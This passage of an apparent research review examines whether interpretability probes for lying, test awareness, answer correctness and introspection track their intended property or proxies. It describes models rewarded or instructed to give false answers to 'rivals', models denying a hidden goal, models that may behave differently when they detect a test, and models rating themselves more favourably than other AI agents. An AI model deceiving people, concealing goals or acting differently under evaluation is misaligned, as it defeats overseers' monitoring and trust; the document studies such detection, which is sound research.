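With an ally, the prescribed answer matches the truth (a = t), so the probe's score is (α + β) × t, and it ranks the ally trials perfectly whenever α + β is positive. With a rival, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth (a = −t), so the score is (α − β) × t. A probe with a weight of 0.6 on truth (α) and 0.4 on the prescribed answer (β) still ranks the rival trials correctly. If the weights are swapped, the probe ranks the rival trials backwards, though its scores on ally trials don't change.

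On rival trials, an ally-trained probe's AUROCs for the true bit and for the prescribed answer must therefore add up to 1. A score of 0.01 for the true bit is equivalent to 0.99 for the prescribed answer, and doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reported an average of 0.376 for deception probes on unfamiliar material after reinforcement learning. Jayabahu didn't test whether the same ambiguity explains that result.

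Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. For each model, one probe learned from ally trials alone and another from both kinds of trial. These are their AUROCs for the true bit on new rival trials, at the model's last layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
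|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The Llama and Mistral models in the last two rows ignored the bit when they answered rivals, so about half their answers were false by chance. Their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the truth. Identical labels can therefore lead to either outcome, and Jayabahu found no simple feature of a model's behaviour that predicts which.

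In several of the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the last layer, it worked perfectly at earlier layers. At the last layer a model is about to produce its answer, so the prescribed answer may be easier to extract there than the bit. If so, this is another case of learning the more available of two equally predictive features.

Reversing the sign of a below-chance probe would correct its ranking of rival trials but ruin its ranking of ally trials. Training on both kinds of trial avoids this problem. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, and no weighted sum of those two can reproduce it, so the probe must have used some other signal that tracks the bit. The probe trained on both kinds also had about twice as many examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

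That other trace may only be a copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright. In a harder version of the game, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for turning the comparison into a bit. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but on the inferred bit it did no better than chance through layer 16 and only later reached 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had worked out. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result. When Jayabahu applied the supposed truth detectors from the original game directly to the inferred bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, which is worse than chance.

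Retraining a probe can also make the model appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions for dealing with rivals. A fixed probe, trained under a fifteenth instruction, had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on rival trials under all 14. Probes trained separately for each instruction, on ally trials, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which might look like evidence that some wordings suppress the truth. For one instruction, the retrained and fixed probes were both 100% accurate on ally trials but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

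### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

In most training data, truth coincides with several other properties. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests in which the correct answer always conflicts with one of these properties.

In the likelihood test, a long scoring game rewards false answers until the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt lets the model disagree with her. The compliance test asks for a sum in a particular format, and only the incorrect answer follows it. For example, if the prompt requires square brackets, the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the incorrect one as "[11]". A probe that tracks the truth should score close to 1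 on all three tests, and one that tracks the competing property should score close to 0.

The researchers also had models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the basic version, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe could get everything right by recognising the prompt. In the shared-prompt version, both answers follow the character prompt. The results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each probe described by its training data, were:

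| Training data | Characters, basic | Characters, shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with or without a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
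| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on plain statements, a standard design, scored 0.982 when truth conflicted with likelihood. But it scored 0.070 on compliance, which means that in 93% of comparisons it rated an incorrect sum in the right brackets as more truthful than a correct sum in the wrong brackets. Likelihood can't easily explain this, given the probe's high score on the first test.

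However, the likelihood test may be easier than it sounds. In the published example, each question comes with a note giving the correct answer, so a probe could do well by detecting when the reply doesn't match the note.

The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the character prompt. One possible reason is that the true answers were now out of place, since the model wouldn't have written them as that character. To check, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false ones were out of place instead, and the probe scored 0.991. Out-of-place text alone therefore doesn't explain the fall, because the score depended on which answer fitted the prompt.

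### Training data that separates the properties

The last row of the table is the researchers' own probe. For its training data, they kept the true and false statements and added questions with instructions to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt says always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both possible replies go into the training data, and "Yes" is labeled "honest" even though it disobeys the instruction. The model assigns more than 99% of the two replies' combined probability to the wrong but obedient one, so these examples separate truth from likelihood as well as from compliance. They make up a third of the data and serve the same purpose as the rival trials in Jayabahu's game.

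The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the data to produce them. The improvement on the characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. Some of the improvement over the original probe came from reading the activations at the marker that ends the reply, instead of at the last word of the statement. This change raised the basic character score from 0.628 to 0.900, but it raised the compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164, so most of the improvement in compliance came from the added questions.

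On two Gemma models, the new probe's average AUROC on the characters never fell below 0.900. It did less well on fictional worlds, scoring 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3 with the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about such worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three separating tests but only 0.171 on the characters with the shared prompt, so it probably relies on another proxy that the three tests don't cover.

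### False statements that aren't lies

A character's false statement counts as a lie in these tests if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood may do a user the same harm whatever caused it.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, labeled similar statements as honest. They tested two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B on text that resembles deception but isn't meant to fool anyone. One probe was trained using instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other using role-play in which characters had a reason to lie. In one test, the model played an actor and recited the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it was sarcastic or played a game in which only wrong answers counted.

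Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic answers, deliberate wrong answers and recited lines as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36% of the answers when the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, or answered as an alien new to Earth. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

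Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false content or the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive. The high rates support this, but the low ones are harder to interpret. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was nothing false to detect. The sample paraphrase includes an introduction and a closing comment, which may have lowered the reply's average score.

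The two sets of labels can't both be right for the same detector. A probe that flags a character's false beliefs does well on the tests of von Klinski and colleagues and badly on those of Gupta and colleagues. Researchers have to decide whether a lie detector should detect false content, statements the model takes to be false, or an intention to mislead before they can say that it relies on a proxy. Some errors are failures under all three definitions, such as flagging "(13)" as a lie.

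Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, aim to detect statements that the model believes are false, regardless of its intention. Their training data are much broader than those of earlier probes, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They balanced the true and false cases and controlled for transcript length and number of messages.

Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. The earlier answer may be honest or deceptive, and so may the reply. A "yes" is false after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, so the probe needs both the earlier answer and the reply to detect whether the reply is false.

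The most informative test used two models that researchers had trained, one with a particular hidden goal and one without it. Both models denied having the goal, in transcripts with the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell the lies from the honest denials by the text. The best probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Alan Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective at a similar task.

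This result rules out any proxy in the wording of the denial, but not every proxy in the activations, because the two models were trained differently and could differ in other ways. Nothing obvious in the probe's training would have led it to use those differences, so lying seems the more likely explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their data are artificial and that only 5.5% of the transcripts include a model's reasoning, so performance in ordinary use could differ.

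### Readable but not necessarily used

Jayabahu tested whether a model uses the information that a truth probe reads by adding each probe's direction to the model's activations in varying amounts and checking whether its answers to rivals changed. In the rewarded Gemma model, adding the direction from the probe trained on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even though that probe read the bit perfectly.

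In the instructed Gemma model, the same method moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% on trials where the bit was 1. The direction from the ally-trained probe, which ranked those trials backwards, moved it between 16% and 93%. The worse detector of truth therefore influenced the answer more, which would make sense if it tracked the prescribed answer. But each addition pushed every trial the same way, so the additions may only have made the model favour "1" over "0". The experiment therefore can't show whether the model uses the true bit.

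Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in a model told to answer deceptively. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its whole direction from the activations flipped 18% of the model's answers, so the probe seems to overlap with something the model uses.

But the flips didn't make the model more honest. When the researchers removed only the 16 components that mattered most to both the probe and the model, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These components seem to push the model towards saying "true", whether or not that is correct.

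### Test awareness and the look of a test

If a model behaves differently during tests, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect test awareness, usually with benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. But benchmark questions, unlike chat messages, have lettered options and fixed templates, so the training labels can't separate a prompt's purpose from its format.

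Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated them by crossing the two. A language model rewrote users' chat requests as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning benchmark served as test prompts in a casual format. The standard probe, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned only from ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. A paired probe learned from all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

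| Prompt | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening line of a test dialogue | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat request | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat request rewritten as a benchmark question | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat requests used in training. A formal, academic tone doesn't explain it either, since the probe classified almost no chat requests as tests when they had that tone but no benchmark format.

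The paired probe shows that something in the activations other than format separates the two groups. Devbunova interprets this as a signal of context, but it could also reflect where the prompts came from. All the ordinary prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats, and none of the test prompts did. A probe could do well by recognising the subjects people raise in those chats. Opening lines of dialogues are also an odd example of a test, because a reader might not guess a dialogue's purpose from its first line alone.

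Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing safety. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. Real users could send such requests, so the prompts may not contain enough evidence that they are tests. Even so, the result does not support the idea that the paired probe recognises tests in general.

Format also misleads models when researchers ask them whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on ordinary transcripts, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score was 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

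Probes seemed to do much better. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions from another dataset, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, some models' own answers became much less accurate, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the models internally represent the difference between tests and ordinary use, regardless of format.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reports that a classifier using only word counts could separate the test prompts in the same dataset from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choice" and "would", while the ordinary ones were real requests, with words such as "write" and "message". The probe may therefore have been detecting a prompt's subject, which stays the same when the prompt is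 reworded without changing its meaning.

### How the probe's own prompts affect the score

Researchers build other test-awareness probes by writing pairs of prompts, one stating that the model is being tested and the other that it is in ordinary use. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. Researchers then compare the probe scores between models, often to see whether larger models are more aware of tests.

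Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of announcing ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and kept the task in each prompt identical. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the description of ordinary use could move the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Correlations across four models are normally weak evidence, but the trends largely reappeared when Noël split the scoring questions in half, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain them. In two other model families, the correlation was also positive for some pairs and negative for others.

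The directions depended on the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37.

To estimate how reliably the scores compare models, Noël used a standard formula from psychological testing:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

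M is the variance due to real differences between models. W measures how much the ranking of models changes with the wording, I measures how much it changes with the questions, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher uses k wordings and n sets of questions. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, W was about 13 times as large as I. Reliability with a single wording was 0.018, and unlimited questions would have raised it only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541, which is below the usual standard of 0.80.

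Scoring is another problem, because researchers commonly report the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5 at any layer. With dozens of layers, even a meaningless direction will score well at one of them. Noël took the prompt pairs from one published study and randomly swapped the two sides of each pair, so that the resulting directions no longer pointed from ordinary use to tests. They still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores.

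Noël doesn't conclude that models are unaware of tests. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.60 between probe score and model size across 15 models, and it fell only to 0.56 after a correction for choosing the best layer. Noël couldn't check how the correlation would change with different wordings.

### From format to context in larger models

Models of different sizes also give different reasons for judging whether a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights to classify prompts as tests or ordinary use and explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, more than 90% of the reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial details such as made-up websites.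 In models with around 12 billion weights, this share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

A model's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer, as with the judges that never mentioned a date label. So Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Mini and about 45% in Medium. The larger model drew on more of the prompt, which fits a shift towards context but could also mean that it combined a greater number of superficial cues.

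A model that remembers a question from a well-known mathematics benchmark has good evidence that it is taking a test, but a student might paste the same question into a chat for help with homework. Recognising the question is therefore a proxy for the prompt's purpose, though probably a better one than the presence of lettered answer options.

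## Confidence scores and self-reports

Researchers also train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. A probe could score well by detecting how hard the question looks, without any information about what this particular model has learned. Similarly, a teacher who has never met a student can guess that the student is more likely to know the capital of France than the capital of Burkina Faso. A high score therefore may not show that the model has information about what it knows.

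### How much the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several features of a question that help predict a wrong answer. A model may be better at science than at history, so the subject alone helps predict errors. Yes/no questions are easier to guess correctly than open ones. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a correct answer that names another field counts as an error, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have this fault.

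To measure how much such features contribute, they bring in an outsider. sBERT is a small language model that turns a sentence into numbers representing its meaning. It has only 22.7 million weights, so it probably knows few of the answers. Seo and colleagues first have Llama-3-8B answer the questions and mark its answers. They then train a classifier to predict those marks from sBERT's output for each question. The classifier's score on new questions is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). A second classifier, the probe, learns the same task from Llama's own activations, and the difference estimates what self-knowledge adds:

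contribution of self-knowledge ≈ score from the model's own activations − AQE

The table gives AUROCs for ParaRel (short factual questions) and Explain (questions that require longer answers). In the "new subjects" rows, the training and test questions come from different subject areas.

| Dataset | Outsider (AQE) | Probe on Llama's activations | Llama's confidence in a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
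| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 |

On ParaRel, the outsider's margin above 0.5 is 84% of the probe's. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored only 0.03 higher than the outsider. On new subjects both scores fall, but the outsider's falls further, so the probe's lead grows from 0.06 to 0.13. On Explain, however, the lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.07, so some of what looked like self-knowledge there also depended on familiar subjects.

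The score in the last column uses far less information, only the probabilities of Llama's most likely first words when it is told to answer in one word. This score is worse on the original tests but holds up on new subjects, where it beats the probe on ParaRel.

The subtraction is only a rough guide because the two sources of information overlap. Suppose the subject of a question and the model's sense of its own memory each gave an AUROC of 0.80, and both together also gave 0.80. The formula would put the model's self-knowledge at zero, although a probe might be using that self-knowledge. The formula can also overstate self-knowledge. A small outside model may not recognise that a name is obscure, and the larger model's better understanding of the question would then be counted as self-knowledge.

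*Masked by Consensus* (2026) defines privileged knowledge as internal information that predicts correctness and is specific to the model, such as whether it managed to retrieve a fact. Any other model can pick up the public features of a question, so the natural test is to compare a probe on the model's own activations with a probe on another language model's activations, both trained to predict whether the first model answers correctly. Since models tend to fail on the same questions, the most useful questions for this test are those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

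### The model's opinion of its answer

Even a probe that detects something specific to the model may be detecting the model's judgement of its answer rather than the answer's correctness. When asked to check their answers, models usually accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones, so training labels for correctness mostly match the model's judgements too. Lu (2026) separated the two in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*.

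Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept one right answer and one wrong one, so the question's difficulty couldn't indicate which was right. Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and counted only confident judgements, where the probability of "yes" was at least 70% or at most 30%. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before asking for the judgement.

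Lu trained probes only on correctness in four models, training on mathematics and testing on questions about film actors, then the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

Lu then tried to isolate each property by comparing average activations for the four kinds of answer:

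judgement direction = ½ × [(right, accepted − right, rejected) + (wrong, accepted − wrong, rejected)]

correctness direction = ½ × [(right, accepted − wrong, accepted) + (right, rejected − wrong, rejected)]

On conflicting cases from the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, so it mostly tracked the model's judgement instead. Differences in answer length and in the probability of the answer's wording didn't explain this.

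One possible reason is that a yes/no label is coarse. If the model accepts right answers with 99% confidence and wrong ones with 75%, both count as accepted, so the difference between them still partly reflects the model's opinion of whether each answer is right. The pattern held at other confidence thresholds, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

Such a probe could still be useful in ordinary conditions, where the model's opinion is often right. It would fail on confident mistakes, which are the errors a developer most needs to catch. How often that happens is unclear, because Lu used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and models of at most 14 billion weights. Subtracting the AQE wouldn't expose the problem, because the model's opinion is information about the model, so it would count as self-knowledge even when mistaken.

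### A signal that text features don't explain

If the target property is the model's opinion, tracking that opinion is not an error. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They later showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. A probe read the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model had processed the request to check it.

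The probe predicted the upcoming yes or no with an AUROC of 0.986. To test whether the probe could be using surface features of the text, Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies and on the lengths of the question and answer. It scored 0.564, barely better than guessing. The best combination of behavioural measures, such as stated confidence and whether the answer was right, scored 0.908.

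Word frequencies are a weaker external baseline than sBERT, which could recognise that two differently worded questions concern the same subject. But Kumaran and colleagues also used 20 sampled answers per question to estimate how difficult each one was for this model. A probe for this difficulty used a direction almost unrelated to the first probe's (similarity 0.007), so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the first probe's results.

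Blurring the answer in the model's input reduced d′, a measure of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations in a middle layer at only the line break raised d′ to 0.89. Restoring them at either of two later positions did not raise it, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from those positions. Removing the information at the line break alone did not impair this ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same signal.

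The probe therefore very likely reads an evaluation that the model later uses. That evaluation is much less reliable than you might expect from the 0.986, since the model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

The evidence is weaker for a second claim, that the activations can be used to predict which errors the model can fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe achieved an AUROC of 0.614 in predicting whether the new answer would be right, only slightly above the 0.585 for text features. The probe did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, with 0.774 against 0.568 for behavioural measures.

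### Reporting an injected concept

A probe reads a model's state from outside, but a developer could also ask the model to describe its state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for counting the reply as introspection. The first, accuracy, requires the description to be true. The second, grounding, requires it to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that has learned to call itself a transformer is accurate on that point without having inspected its state.

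The third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the model's report through processing inside the network. A model fails this criterion if it keeps mentioning oceans and then infers from its own sentences that it is thinking about oceans. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the state as its own before putting it into words. For example, if researchers stimulate the concept of love, the model might complete "I am thinking about" with "love". The sentence is true, but the stimulation may only have made the model more likely to produce that word, without the model first registering the state.

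Lindsey tested grounding by changing the model's internal state directly. To get a direction for a concept such as "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

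At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward agreement doesn't explain these successes. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it talk about any concept after a "no", so it wasn't reporting injections just to get a chance to mention the concept.

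These trials show that a change inside the network can alter a model's report before its output reveals the change. They provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, as Lindsey acknowledges. A mechanism that detects unusual activity could produce the "yes", and a tendency to mention dust could then supply the name. The model would then pass the test even if it never represented "a thought about dust".

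### Unusual states and privileged access

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines that possibility and questions a second line of evidence, from Li Ji-An and colleagues. They had used a model's activations to sort sentences into two groups, then shown the model labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. Success seemed to require the model to have access to its own activations. But the labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical actions, so the model could have worked them out by judging the ethics of each sentence.

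Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe's labels still depended on the activations but no longer matched any obvious meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. When the labels came instead from the main direction of variation in the activations, a classifier given only the unprocessed input words did at least as well as the model.

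So success on the original task doesn't require privileged access. But the shuffled labels don't show that models lack such access, because they define an arbitrary direction that may play no part in the model's computations. A model might be unable to report that direction but able to report other internal states, just as a person who can't report the combined activity of a random set of neurons may still be able to report a headache.

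Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result for injected concepts, with a fair number of detections and few false reports. But when Singh and colleagues added trials that changed only the prompt, with instructions such as "You are obsessed with X", both models often reported an injection there too. Offering "the text was manipulated" as a third answer didn't help. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

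This is consistent with a model detecting only that something is unusual. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could name an injected word when asked about their thoughts and still copy out the sentence they were reading. They distinguished the word from the sentence better than they could have by only detecting something unusual, but the question told them which one to report.

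### Ratings that follow the question

Injected concepts are an artificial test, but companies already ask models to rate their ordinary states, for example in welfare assessments. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. They asked for a rating from 0 to 9 at every turn of 100 conversations per model, then deleted the question so it couldn't affect later turns.

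The researchers measured each probe's score twice, over the model's previous reply and at the point where the model began to answer the rating question. Before the question, a one-standard-deviation rise in the probe's score went with a rise of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. After the question, the rise in the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. Among the model–state pairs with a clear positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it.

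Asking the model about feelings shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of its next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as far, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

The later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting the number the model is about to give. But when Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the average rating moved as expected, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. The ratings are therefore partly grounded, in Lindsey's sense, but they still provide little information about the state the developer wanted to measure.

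The ratings are also unspecific. A rating was linked more strongly to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. Models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user almost as much as with their ratings of "the assistant".

### Descriptions that fit any assistant

Developers might also ask a model what it would do in a situation they can't easily test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked such predictions on nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking. They measured how often each model behaved in a certain way under different conditions, for instance how often it abandoned a correct answer in each school subject. They then asked it to predict those rates. As a control, they asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. These are the average correlations with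 the model's actual behaviour:

| Information in the question | Model's answer about itself | Its answer about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The last column averages several models, which removes some random error and gives it an advantage. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers were checked against individual models' behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they contained almost nothing specific to the model that gave them.

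This matters only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of behaviour that is specific to one model as

1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour ÷ highest correlation that noise allows)²

If the two correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, the share would be 0.44. The actual share was about 0.04 for a test of general capability, which left self-knowledge almost nothing to add, and about 0.97 for evaluations of how agents follow policies. On the two policy evaluations, asking the model about itself worked better than asking about AI agents in general (0.11 and 0.22 against −0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21), so the improvement seems to have come from the wording of the question rather than from any private knowledge.

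Models also gave more flattering answers to first-person questions. Those that saw only a description predicted harmful behaviour in themselves 15 percentage points less often than in AI agents generally. Three leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not clearly better than smaller models at describing themselves, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

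None of this contradicts Lindsey's result. A model could detect an injected concept, which is present in its activations while it answers, and still have no way of detecting its own tendency to give in to pressure, which shows up only across many conversations.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

In Lindsey's experiment, the injected concepts were also out of place in the conversation. A separating test would vary the two independently. Here is what each explanation predicts:

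| Trial | Detector of injections | Alarm for anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Inject an unrelated concept | Report | Report |
| Inject the concept already under discussion | Report | No report |
| Introduce an unrelated concept through the prompt | No report | Report |
| Change nothing | No report | No report |

Singh and colleagues ran the third kind of trial on open models, and Anthropic could run all four on Claude. In the second kind, an injection that adds little to what is already active may be too weak for the model to notice. Singh and colleagues also recommend checking whether injections make the activations larger. If they do, researchers should test large activations without an injection and injections that leave the size unchanged.

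Passing the test would show that a model can detect injections, but a simple internal trigger might be enough to pass. Singh and colleagues would therefore also look for signs that other parts of the computation use the signal as information about the model's own processing, such as to hedge or ask for help.

However, a model's use of a confidence signal is only weak evidence that the signal tracks its ability. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt at the end of a model's reasoning, then let it continue and choose between answering and calling a tool. Across nine open models and two tasks, inserting doubt rather than confidence raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But the changed decisions suited the model's ability only 2 points more often than a random selection would have. The models acted on the inserted sentences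 with little sign of checking them against what they could do.

The decisive test of a model's reports about its ordinary behaviour is whether they are more accurate than those of an outsider with the same information, on traits the outsider couldn't guess. A 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, comes close to this test. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o to choose products for 100 fictional people, giving each person random weights for features such as price. The training examples showed only the choices. When asked how much each feature had mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of people's preferences wasn't enough. The fine-tuned models may have stored facts about their preferences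 rather than observed a decision as they made it, but their reports contained information that an outsider reading the same question could not have supplied.

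## Finding proxies that nobody has named

Separating tests and counterfactual pairs work only if somebody already suspects a proxy. Hospital staff who have never thought about metal tokens won't collect X-rays that show the token without the disease, or the disease without the token. A partial-input test needs less foresight, but it doesn't identify which cue the model uses. Several groups have tried to automate the search for proxies.

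### Answers that word counts can predict

If a program that can't do a task still predicts the right answers, something simpler must be giving them away. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tried this on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks of legal, moral, spatial and other reasoning. Their classifiers used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a question, or a few measures of readability. Because the benchmarks had different numbers of options, they scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa:

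κ = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

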